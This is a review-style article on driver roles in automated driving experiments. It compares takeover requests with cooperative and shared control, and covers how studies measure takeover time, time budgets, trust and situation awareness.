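# Takeover and cooperative control in automated driving experiments: effects on trust, awareness and oversight

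## What role does each kind of experiment give the driver?

In experiments on automated driving, people sit in a simulator or a test car whose software does some or all of the driving, and researchers record what they do when the software can't handle a situation alone. The experiments differ in the driver's role. In a takeover condition, the automation hands full control to the driver. In a cooperative condition, the automation stays active and the driver shares either the steering or a decision with it. Researchers compare the two because most driving automation works only on certain roads or in certain weather, and someone has to decide what the driver should do outside those conditions.

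### One blocked lane, four jobs

A car is driving itself along a two-lane country road. A van is stopped in its lane, and the car can pass only by entering the oncoming lane.

In a full-takeover experiment, the car sounds a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The driver, who may be busy with a non-driving task such as a game, must put it aside, look up, identify the problem, decide whether to stop or pass, and then steer and brake alone. The driver must do all of this within the time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the automation can no longer handle the situation.

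With shared steering, the driver's hands are already on the wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels the car's planned path as a gentle pull and can follow or resist it.

Maneuver approval requires less movement from the driver. A touchscreen shows a question, the driver looks down the road and taps yes or no, and the car does the steering. Walch, Woide and colleagues created nearly this situation in *Cooperative Overtaking*, a 2019 laboratory study in which a slower car blocked the automation's view of oncoming traffic and drivers approved the overtaking on a touchscreen.

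Under continuous supervision, the automation steers and sets the speed while the driver watches both the road and the automation. The system does not ask the driver to take over or to answer a question. The driver's main job is to catch silent failures, which are automation errors that come without a warning, such as the car not slowing for a van or pulling out in front of a truck.

### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

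The usual vocabulary for these roles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for these experiments. They differ in who watches the road for events that need a response and who is the fallback, meaning who responds when the automation fails or leaves the conditions its makers designed it for.

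| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Automation | Driver | Driver | Supervising driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Automation | Automation | The person, on request | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Passenger |

A Level 2 driver must be ready to drive immediately, with or without a warning. A Level 3 user may stop monitoring but must stay receptive. SAE International distinguishes the two, since a person can become aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it. The Level 3 user must respond if a burst tire pulls the car to the left, but need not respond if the glass falls out of a mirror. After a takeover request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds". A Level 4 car may prompt the passenger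 to drive, but it must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, so safety does not depend on the passenger's response.

The takeover design therefore belongs to Level 3 and continuous supervision to Level 2. Maneuver approval is harder to place. The standard gives the example of a Level 3 overtaking feature that the user activates and that then detects and responds to traffic by itself. A person who starts such a maneuver has no duty to check the road. In the touchscreen study by Walch and colleagues, the automation could not detect oncoming traffic, so the driver had to watch for it. The request on the screen could look the same in both cases. Shared steering is also hard to place, because the levels assign each part of the driving to a human or a system and have no separate category for both steering at once. The drafters wanted clear boundaries between levels, and one of them told the magazine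 Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus".

### Which decisions the driver keeps

A second scale, from the psychologist John Michon, sorts driving decisions by how long they take. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) gives rough times for each level. Strategic decisions, such as the destination and the route, come up over minutes or hours. Tactical decisions take seconds to minutes and concern maneuvers, such as changing lanes, crossing a junction, and passing a van or waiting behind it. Operational control is the steering, braking and accelerating done from one fraction of a second to the next.

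A takeover gives the driver the tactical and operational work at the same time. In haptic shared control, the driver's role is mainly operational, though a driver who pushes hard enough against the wheel also makes a tactical choice. In maneuver approval, the driver makes one tactical decision and does not steer. A supervising driver keeps the tactical work of watching and planning, and is also the backup for the automation's operational work. Strategic decisions play little part in these roles, and SAE excludes them from its definition of the driving task.

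How long the driver stays involved also matters, because results from drivers who hold the wheel for a whole trip may not apply well to drivers who tap a screen once in ten minutes. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, reserve the word "cooperation" for short, self-contained exchanges above the operational level, and call continuous involvement "shared control". They give two prototypes as examples of continuous involvement. In H-Mode, driver and automation influence the car at the same time, and the driver's share can vary. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver picks one maneuver after another from a menu, and the car carries each one out. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, whose framework Walch's group disputes, treat shared control as cooperation at the operational level. The broad term "cooperative condition" follows Flemisch.

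### When is a takeover complete?

*Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, a 2017 taxonomy by Wintersberger, Green and Riener, uses "handover" for the transfer of control to the driver and distinguishes three kinds. A scheduled handover is one the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. An imminent handover comes up on the road, as with the van. A driver can also start one without being asked.

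They then divide the process into phases. During preparation, the automation plans the transfer. In the perception phase, the driver notices the signal, and in the suspension phase, the driver stops any other activity, which may mean putting down a sandwich or turning a seat around. The handover is "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to drive, and "full" only when the driver is also completely aware of the situation.

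Most studies measure takeover time from the request to the sufficient handover, when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. This time can be short even if the driver has not yet seen an oncoming truck. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest identifying the sufficient handover by physical thresholds, such as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing a pedal by five percent. For the full handover, they suggest using glances at the road and mirrors and the steadiness of the driving, but they do not define all the endpoints. They also object to studies that report only a minimum or average time, because a safe design has to suit slow drivers too.

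The return of control to the automation, called the "handback", has its own phases: initialization, the handback itself, and the driver's re-engagement in other activities. In most studies, control transfers instantly. It could also transfer gradually, in which case a takeover would include a period of shared control.

### Trust, awareness and oversight

Trust is the attitude that the automation will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver who believes the car will brake for a van ahead trusts it. Reliance is what the driver leaves to the automation, for instance by watching a film while the van gets closer. Trust and reliance can differ, since people may rate a car highly on a trust questionnaire and still keep a foot over the brake. Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do, so the driver leaves an empty straight road to the car but looks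 up before a bend that its sensors cannot cover. Merat and colleagues describe the opposite, complacency, as overreliance that results from trusting a system more than it deserves.

Merat and colleagues adopt the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is around the car, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. A driver sees the van, understands from its flashing lights that it will stay where it is, and anticipates that the truck will arrive before there is time to pass. A driver who has only seen the van has completed just the first part.

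The same paper defines the "loop" that drivers are said to fall out of. A driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the situation, while a driver on the loop only monitors. Anyone who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even someone steering by hand while daydreaming. These states lie on a continuum. For example, Merat and colleagues describe automation that steers but feeds its forces back through the wheel, which keeps the driver partly in the loop.

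On the country road, shared steering should keep the driver in the loop, and supervision should keep them on it. The takeover design lets the driver be out of the loop until the request comes. Maneuver approval may allow this too, but the driver then has to resume monitoring before giving a meaningful answer. Merat and colleagues doubt that the neat Level 3 division works in practice, because a driver whom the designers have deliberately taken out of the loop may still need to keep monitoring to be receptive to a request. They left to further studies the question of whether people can move safely from out of the loop to in the loop without a period of monitoring first.

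Oversight means noticing when the automation is wrong and correcting it in time, without needless intervention. SAE International uses a similar term, "supervise", which covers both monitoring and responding. In its example, a driver sees that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. The condition about needless intervention is needed because a driver who grabs the wheel at every parked van, including those the car was about to avoid, will miss no failures but still oversee the car poorly.

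### How an experiment assigns a role

An experimental condition is one version of the drive that the researchers set up, such as "takeover request at the van" or "approval question at the van". In a within-subject design, every participant drives every version. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in age or driving experience, but anyone who has met the van once will be looking out for it the next time. Researchers can vary the order to spread this effect across conditions, but the van can still surprise each participant only the first time. In a between-subject design, each participant drives only one version, so the van can be a surprise in every condition. This design needs more participants, and one group may happen to contain the better drivers.

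Under either design, the versions should differ only in what the researchers want to study. That is difficult when they are studying a role, because the system's design and the instructions to the user determine it together, according to SAE International. Two participants can use the same simulator and software but have different roles. One who is told "watch the road at all times" is a Level 2 driver, and one who is told "you may read until the alarm sounds" is a Level 3 user. A role in this sense is what the user is expected to do, so SAE International says that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. Researchers who find supervisors looking at their phones have measured how far the participants' behavior departs from their role.

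The interface also gives the driver a role, which sometimes conflicts with the instructions. Drivers are inclined to hold a wheel that resists their hands and to press a large button. Merat and colleagues list marketing among the possible causes of unintended use. According to an analysis of the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, cited by Walch and colleagues, the name "Autopilot" had encouraged inappropriate trust, and the designers were more to blame than the driver.

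On public roads, the law also helps define the driver's role. A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft gave an active system the full tactical and operational functions, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asked regulators not to place responsibility on the user while the system is driving, and to make the role of "driver" or "fallback user" consistent across countries. Simulator participants face no legal consequences or real collisions, so the briefing has to take the place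 of the law, and small differences in its wording may matter a good deal.

### The case for cooperation

The best-known argument for moving from takeovers to cooperation comes from Marcel Walch and other researchers at Ulm University in Germany. They argue that even with enough time to take over, drivers with poor situation awareness can respond late or wrongly, and may steer unsteadily for a while after they resume control. Frequent takeovers could also teach drivers to distrust the car, while rare ones could let their skills fade and make them complacent. At the van, the automation may be able to steer and lack only one fact, such as whether the oncoming lane is clear. The driver would then only need to supply that fact and could leave the steering to the automation.

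The Ulm group sets four requirements for such an interface. Mutual predictability means that the driver and the system can anticipate each other's actions. The driver knows that the car will wait behind the van for an answer, and the system can predict that the driver will respond. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, so the driver can call off the pass when a truck appears. A shared situation representation gives both the same picture of the problem, for instance through a display that marks the stretch of road the sensors cannot cover. The last requirement is calibrated trust, without which the driver might approve a maneuver merely because the car proposed it.

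This is a design proposal, and parts of it are open to challenge. A driver who has been reading is as far out of the loop when a question appears as when an alarm sounds, and tapping to approve without thinking takes less effort than swerving without thinking. The Ulm researchers recognise this problem and propose that the system ask only when it has established that the driver is able to cooperate, which requires a reliable way to assess the driver. The requirement of a shared picture also complicates any test. If the approving driver gets a display of the hidden road and the driver who takes over gets only an alarm, the display could explain a better result for approval. A fair comparison would give both drivers the same picture and the same amount of time.

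## How is a takeover condition built, and how much time does it allow?

Researchers building a takeover condition must decide how much warning to give, what the driver does beforehand, how much traffic surrounds the car and how much practice the driver gets. Several of these choices can each change the measured takeover time by half a second or more, and that difference is easy to mistake for an effect of the driver's role.

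### One trial from start to finish

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands that built its takeover conditions in the usual way. After ten minutes of practice, each of the 57 participants went through nine takeovers in a driving simulator.

Each trial started with the automation driving at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a non-driving task called the n-back. The driver pressed a button whenever a moving blue box returned to the position it had held n steps earlier. The value of n was 0, 1 or 2, and higher values made the task harder. The system limit came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, when the car was seven seconds, or about 194 meters, from a crash blocking its lane. The takeover request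 was three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" on the windshield.

The driver dropped the task and started to steer or brake, and the takeover time ended at this first deliberate input. The driver then pulled out to the left, passed the crash, returned to the right lane and steadied the car. Once the situation felt safe, the driver gave control back to the automation. In a break after each trial, drivers rated their satisfaction and their fear of an accident, and said how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

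The random timing keeps drivers from guessing when the request will come. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, trial length varied from three to five minutes for the same reason. Experimenters can easily give the moment away by accident. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), an experiment with 37 drivers, the experimenter told participants about 60 seconds before each request to start their non-driving task, and an attentive participant could have learned to treat that instruction as an early warning. The hazard can also give the moment away. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) excluded studies in which the hazard and the request appeared at different moments. In one, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so it was unclear which one drivers had responded to.

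### Where the clock stops

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel or after pressing a button. Others end it at the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%.

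Suppose a driver on the country road hears the request, grabs the wheel after 1.4 seconds, looks at the van and the oncoming lane, and begins to brake after 3.1 seconds. The takeover time is 1.4 seconds under the first definition and 3.1 seconds under the second. The driver does most of the looking and deciding between those two moments. Two earlier studies in the review found that the time to physical readiness hardly changes between takeover scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. An experiment that measures only until the driver's hands are on the wheel could therefore miss the effect of a difficult situation, so the review measures to the first deliberate input.

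Papers differ in their terms as well as their measurements. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, which reports tests with real vehicles, uses "takeover time" for the time from the driver's takeover to the collision and "takeover reaction time" for the time from the request to the driver's response. A reader who compares numbers across papers has to check which interval each number covers.

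### What the experimenter's choices do to takeover time

Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used simulators, and five used a real car. Their most useful analysis compared conditions within single studies, where researchers had changed one setting and kept the others the same. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time.

| Change in the set-up | Effect on mean takeover time | Evidence |
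|---|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | 1.35 s slower | Statistically significant |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Statistically significant |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | Statistically significant |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower | Statistically significant |
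| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | 1.41 s faster | Five studies or fewer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower | Five studies or fewer |
| Request that drivers can anticipate | 0.54 s faster | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of none | 0.49 s slower | Five studies or fewer |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. A driver with 20 seconds, unlike one with four, checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. Takeover time therefore partly reflects the deadline the experimenter set. The longest average in the collection, 19.8 seconds, comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Participants in another experiment, who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, averaged 0.87 seconds.

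Urgency is closely related to the time budget but also includes how dangerous the situation is. Zhang and colleagues rated a situation as highly urgent if a collision would follow within eight seconds, or if participants were told to react as fast as possible. Mean takeover times were 2.25 seconds at high urgency, 3.03 at medium and 3.95 at low. Differences in urgency can make comparisons across studies misleading. Drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over faster (2.66 seconds) than drivers who only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road (3.43 seconds), but this was because experimenters had tended to put the harder decisions into the urgent scenarios.

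Practice complicates the results of within-subject experiments, which made up 92 of the 129 studies. If a second takeover is one second faster than the first, an average over nine takeovers mostly describes people who are already used to the procedure, whereas a driver on the road may go months before getting a first request.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effects together by fitting a model to the logarithm of the mean takeover time, so each setting multiplies the time instead of adding to it. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for the baseline, an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request and a hands-free visual task. A handheld device multiplies this by about 1.26, to 2.71 seconds, and having to take account of other road users multiplies it by about 1.20. Both together give about 3.25 seconds. If an experiment gave the takeover group a phone to hold and left the cooperative group's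 hands free, the phone alone could account for a difference of half a second or more.

### Traffic, and a disagreement about it

The best-known figures on traffic come from a 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, with 72 younger and older drivers. They had seven seconds at 120 km/h to deal with a blocked lane, and half of them were holding a hands-free conversation. Liang and colleagues reproduce the average takeover times in their review:

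| Drivers | Empty road | 10 vehicles per km | 20 vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no task | 2.58 s | 3.32 s | 3.52 s |
| Younger, conversation | 2.76 s | 3.70 s | 3.66 s |
| Older, no task | 2.41 s | 3.41 s | 3.41 s |
| Older, conversation | 2.62 s | 3.25 s | 3.56 s |

Going from an empty road to moderate traffic added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds in every group, while going from moderate to dense traffic added little or nothing. The conversation always made less than 0.4 seconds' difference, and the older drivers were about as fast as the younger ones. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age. They suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and taking over promptly even when they could wait.

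By contrast, *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) found significantly shorter takeover times in denser traffic. The experiment tested 26 novice and 25 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator. The paper suggests that driving cultures may differ and deserve study, but the traffic densities tested may explain the result more simply. The experiment compared 10 vehicles per kilometer with 30 and did not include an empty road, whereas the difference in Körber's data is between an empty road and one with traffic. At 30 vehicles per kilometer there may also be no gap to move into, and a driver who can only brake has less to decide and can start sooner.

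### Why an average makes a poor time budget

Zhang and colleagues' overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the values ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each of the 520 values is an average (or a median converted to an average) for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. Individual drivers must have varied more widely, since every group contains people faster and slower than its average. Later papers frequently repeat the mean and range, often with a mistake. Liang and colleagues' review, for example, says they come from 520 takeover cases.

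The distribution is also skewed to the right. Most drivers cluster at fairly short times and a few take far longer, since response times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose eight of ten drivers need 2 seconds, one needs 4 and one needs 8. The median is 2 seconds, but the mean is 2.8. If a designer used the mean as the time budget, two of the ten would not yet have taken over when the car reached the van, and the other eight would have only 0.8 seconds left to avoid it. Real data are skewed in the same direction. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was on average about 12% higher than the median.

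Average times may understate the problem, because studies usually leave out drivers who never respond. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any time budget based on their own averages, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* nevertheless describes 2.72 seconds as "generally considered the minimum time required" for a driver to regain control safely. In its own tests, the takeover requests came, on average, only about half a second before the car left its lane.

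### How much time do researchers recommend?

The most common time budget in the literature is seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten. In their review, Liang and colleagues list the budgets tested in eleven experiments and the budget each experiment's researchers recommended. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. They attribute the spread to differences in drivers, scenarios and speed, and to the lack of an agreed measure of success. One study they cite found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

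Another reason may be the range of budgets tested. In eight of the eleven experiments listed, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one tested. Researchers who compared four seconds with seven recommended seven, those who compared four with eight recommended eight, and those who tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds in a 2024 experiment recommended 15. These experiments show that the shorter budgets were too short, but most didn't include budgets long enough to show where extra time stops helping. An exception is a 2018 experiment by Wan and Wu, who tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable.

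### A budget that adapts to the driver

Liang and colleagues argue against any single number. They propose that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and then add a margin, which they call the takeover buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The prediction could use data on traffic, from sensors in the wheel and pedals, and from a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The buffer covers errors in the prediction and the time needed for the maneuver. The reviewers subtracted takeover times from the recommended budgets in their list and got an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This estimate has the same weakness as the recommendations, because a longer list of tested budgets would probably have produced a longer buffer.

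The review also proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. As the budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, the outcome improves to a peak and then declines slowly, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is a hypothesis that nobody has yet quantified. It also depends on what counts as a good outcome, which the review defines as a combination of safety, comfort and efficiency. Safety probably levels off instead of falling, and comfort need not fall early either. In a 2020 study by Yin and Pan, older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

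The 2025 Delft experiment turned the formula into a rule. The system adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. For example, suppose two drivers are approaching the stopped van at 100 km/h, or 27.8 meters per second. One is watching the road and has a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds, so the budget is 2.5 + 6.35 = 8.85 seconds and the request must come 246 meters before the van. The other is playing a game on a phone and has a predicted time of 4.0 seconds, so the budget is 4.0 + 5.30 = 9.30 seconds, or 258 meters. With a fixed budget of seven seconds, both requests would come at 194 meters. The Delft rule therefore requires the car's sensors to recognize the problem more than 50 meters earlier.

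The rule has a flaw where the buffer changes. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while a slightly slower driver, with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds, gets only 8.40 seconds. A working system would need a smoother transition.

### What the Delft test can show

None of the 57 drivers crashed, but they generally wanted more than the seven seconds they had. Those who had taken longer to respond asked for more time, roughly 0.86 seconds for each additional second of takeover time. Performance and comfort were best when the buffer was five to six seconds. Liang and colleagues' rule matched the drivers' preferred budgets with an average error 13% smaller than that of the fixed seven-second budget.

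This support is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested the rule on the same drivers whose preferences they had used to set the two buffers, which favoured the rule. No driver experienced an adaptive time budget, because every trial allowed seven seconds. The drivers were only asked how much more or less time they would have liked.

The finding about the best buffer has a similar problem. The time budget was fixed at seven seconds and the buffer is what remains after the takeover time, so a buffer of five to six seconds means that the driver responded in one to two seconds. Drivers who responded quickly went on to brake more gently and feel safer, but this could be because they had more time left or because they were more skilled or more alert. The experiment also can't show that the benefits level off beyond six seconds, because buffers could hardly be any longer than that. In earlier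 work, Li and colleagues offered drivers buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and four was the most popular. To settle the question, researchers would have to give comparable drivers different time budgets, including some well above ten seconds.

### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

A driver who steers sharply left 1.2 seconds after the request has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the oncoming lane and brakes after three seconds, but is in far greater danger if a truck is coming. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of hazard, because it tends to occur in urgent situations. Several of the studies they collected found that drivers responded quickly but braked or steered hard when they had little time or a heavy mental workload.

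Researchers therefore also measure the quality of a takeover. Besides crashes, they often record the minimum time to collision during the maneuver, which shows how close the driver came to crashing. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, so a car 50 meters from a stopped van and traveling at 25 meters per second is two seconds from a collision. Maximum deceleration shows how hard the driver braked, and maximum steering angle and lateral acceleration show how sharply the car swerved. Drivers also rate their sense of risk, workload and comfort in questionnaires. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators in the literature and no agreed standard for combining them.

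A single indicator can mislead. A driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a long time to collision, which looks safe, but frightens the passengers and may surprise the car behind. In the Delft experiment, denser traffic made every measure worse. Drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder, steered more sharply, and felt less safe and less satisfied. The n-back task shortened the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, so recording only braking and steering would have missed its effects.

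In the same experiment, drivers who completed their evasive action within one second of their first input performed worse than those who took a little longer, which Liang and colleagues attributed to rushed control and overreaction. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower lateral acceleration than novices.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, study the first seconds after a driver takes back control. Their experiment used a takeover condition despite the paper's title, because pressing the brake switched the automation off and gave the driver full control. The 41 participants, aged 20 to 35, sat in a real car's cockpit in front of a large curved screen. They met a work zone at 100 km/h after watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone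 game or reading a book. Citing earlier research, Sun and colleagues argue that a driver's reaction time and whether their eyes are on the road only weakly predict how well they drive afterwards. They built a driver model with three human limits: imprecise judgment of distance, an exaggerated response to objects that quickly grow larger in view, and a delay between deciding and acting. The model re-estimates these limits from the driver's steering and braking during the takeover. It detected more of the hazardous takeovers than versions with fixed limits, and detected them earlier. A car with such a model could intervene when a driver has taken over promptly but is driving badly.

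### Waking a sleeping driver

Sleep is the most extreme takeover condition, because the driver starts with no awareness of the road. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) told 24 people to sleep no more than four hours one night and tested them in a simulator the next evening. When the automation came on, the seat reclined to 45 degrees. On three drives the participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep, and on a shorter drive they stayed awake listening to a podcast.

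When the takeover request came, the seat rose and drivers had 30 seconds to respond, more than four times the usual budget. A voice told them to take over, and a warning tone sounded every five seconds, becoming continuous after 25 seconds. If they had not responded after 30 seconds, the car stopped. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, after 16.4 seconds on average (SD 6.4). That is six times Zhang and colleagues' mean, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The long deadline and the instruction to press a button affected the takeover time, as did sleep, and drivers had no need to hurry on the straight, empty road.

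Participants woken from stable or deep sleep still showed strong slow brain waves during the takeover, a sign of low arousal. But in the first 30 seconds of manual driving, their heart rate was about 9.5 beats per minute higher than that of participants who were already awake when the request came. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that this was due to stress, because the drivers had to do a demanding task while their brains were still partly asleep. Most of these differences were no longer significant 30 to 60 seconds after the takeover.

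*Strategic naps in automated driving* (2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that takeover times rose mainly after light sleep, while driving errors rose after stable and deep sleep, so the drivers who were slowest to press the button were not the ones who then made the most errors. The groups are small, with ten awakenings from light sleep and three from deep sleep, and participants always did the waking drive before the sleeping drive of the same session. Longer naps lengthened takeover times but did not increase errors, so limiting naps to 40 minutes, as some pilots do, would not reliably protect a driver.

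Even 30 seconds may be too little time to resume driving safely after sleep, although it was enough to press a button. *Resync* (2021) summarizes earlier experiments by Wörle and colleagues, in which sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds. The woken participants drove significantly worse when they had 15 seconds to take over, while 60 seconds appeared to be sufficient. At 100 km/h, giving 60 seconds' notice requires identifying the blocked lane almost 1.7 kilometers in advance, which is feasible for a motorway exit on the map but hardly for a van that stopped a minute ago.

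## How aware of the traffic are drivers when control returns?

A driver can take over quickly without having understood the traffic. Researchers can't observe situation awareness directly, so they infer it from what drivers remember, how they rate their own awareness, where they look and how they respond to a hazard. Each of these measures can be misleading.

### How researchers measure awareness

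The most widely used test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the driver about the traffic. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025), for example, included two questions for each of the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness. If the driver was about to pass a van, a question about perception might be whether anything was in the oncoming lane, and a question about anticipation might be whether an oncoming truck would arrive before the driver could pass. The answers show only what the driver knew at the moment of the freeze, and they depend on memory. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites earlier work by Gugerty in which people forgot where some cars were while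 still reporting the positions of others.

Self-ratings are easier to collect. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks drivers how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. But drivers don't know what they have missed, so someone who never saw a truck may feel fully informed. Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people short animated clips of motorway traffic and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a map. Participants who found the task difficult, or the clips too short, were not significantly less accurate than the others.

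Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a model to predict drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness from gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and driver characteristics. Its predictions correlated well (0.78) with the ratings that 44 drivers gave every 30 seconds in a simulator. The researchers had only those ratings to check the model against, so it predicts how aware drivers feel, which may differ from how aware they are.

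The timing of a rating matters too. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 466 takeovers by the 57 drivers in the Delft experiment. Drivers with higher awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive responses. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, which is what the driver can handle minus what the task demands. The analysis drew partly on eye movements, but drivers rated themselves after each takeover, and those who had just swerved badly may have given themselves lower ratings because of it.

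Eye trackers record continuously without interrupting the drive, but they show only where the eyes point, not how the driver interprets the view. A driver can look straight at a stopped van while thinking about a message, or see it and assume it is moving. *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that drivers with higher scores on SAGAT, a test of situation awareness, spread their gaze more evenly over the scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter found no significant link between gaze and accuracy, but they had usable eye data from only 21 people.

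The newest gaze studies also have difficulty showing what drivers know about the traffic. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculated an awareness score for 27 simulator drivers from their pupil size and eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover request. The score helped to predict how soon drivers pressed the takeover button. But during that time the drivers had a video, the news or their messages to attend to, so the score may largely describe how people look at a screen. Wan and colleagues call the score a proxy and did not separately test what the drivers knew about the traffic. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) studied 34 simulator drivers who had no non-driving task. During automation, these drivers looked at the car's own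 tablet for long periods. Eye tracking records this as looking away from the road, but the tablet showed the speed limit and upcoming roadworks.

A driver's response to a hazard is the measure most closely related to safety, but it depends on more than awareness. A driver who brakes late may not have noticed the hazard, or may have noticed it and expected the car to brake. A driver may also brake promptly just because the alarm sounded, without having noticed the hazard.

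### Does late braking show poor awareness?

In an early and influential comparison, *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, Merat and Jamson (2009) had 39 people drive two similar 18-kilometer stretches of road in the University of Leeds simulator, one manually and one with automation. The automation steered, drove at 40 mph and stayed two seconds behind the car in front. Drivers took their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, but the researchers reminded them to oversee the driving at all times.

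On each stretch, the car in front braked hard three times, once for a traffic light, once for an oncoming car turning across the road and once for a car pulling out of a side road. Drivers could see each event developing about three seconds before the car in front braked. The automation's strongest braking was less than half as hard as that car's, so the driver had to step in.

People braked on average 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving manually, and 1.9 seconds after it with the automation on. When a car came out of a side road, almost all of them braked only after the automation's collision alarm, and 20 of the 39 did so at a traffic light.

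Merat and Jamson took the delay as a sign of reduced awareness, but added that it might also reflect too much trust. Drivers may have seen the car pull out and left the automation to deal with it, since the researchers had told them that an alarm would sound if the automation could not cope. Drivers also take longer to reach the brake when their foot is resting on the floor than when it is already at the pedals. The 1.5-second difference therefore combines the effects of lost awareness, trust, the instructions and leg movement, in unknown proportions.

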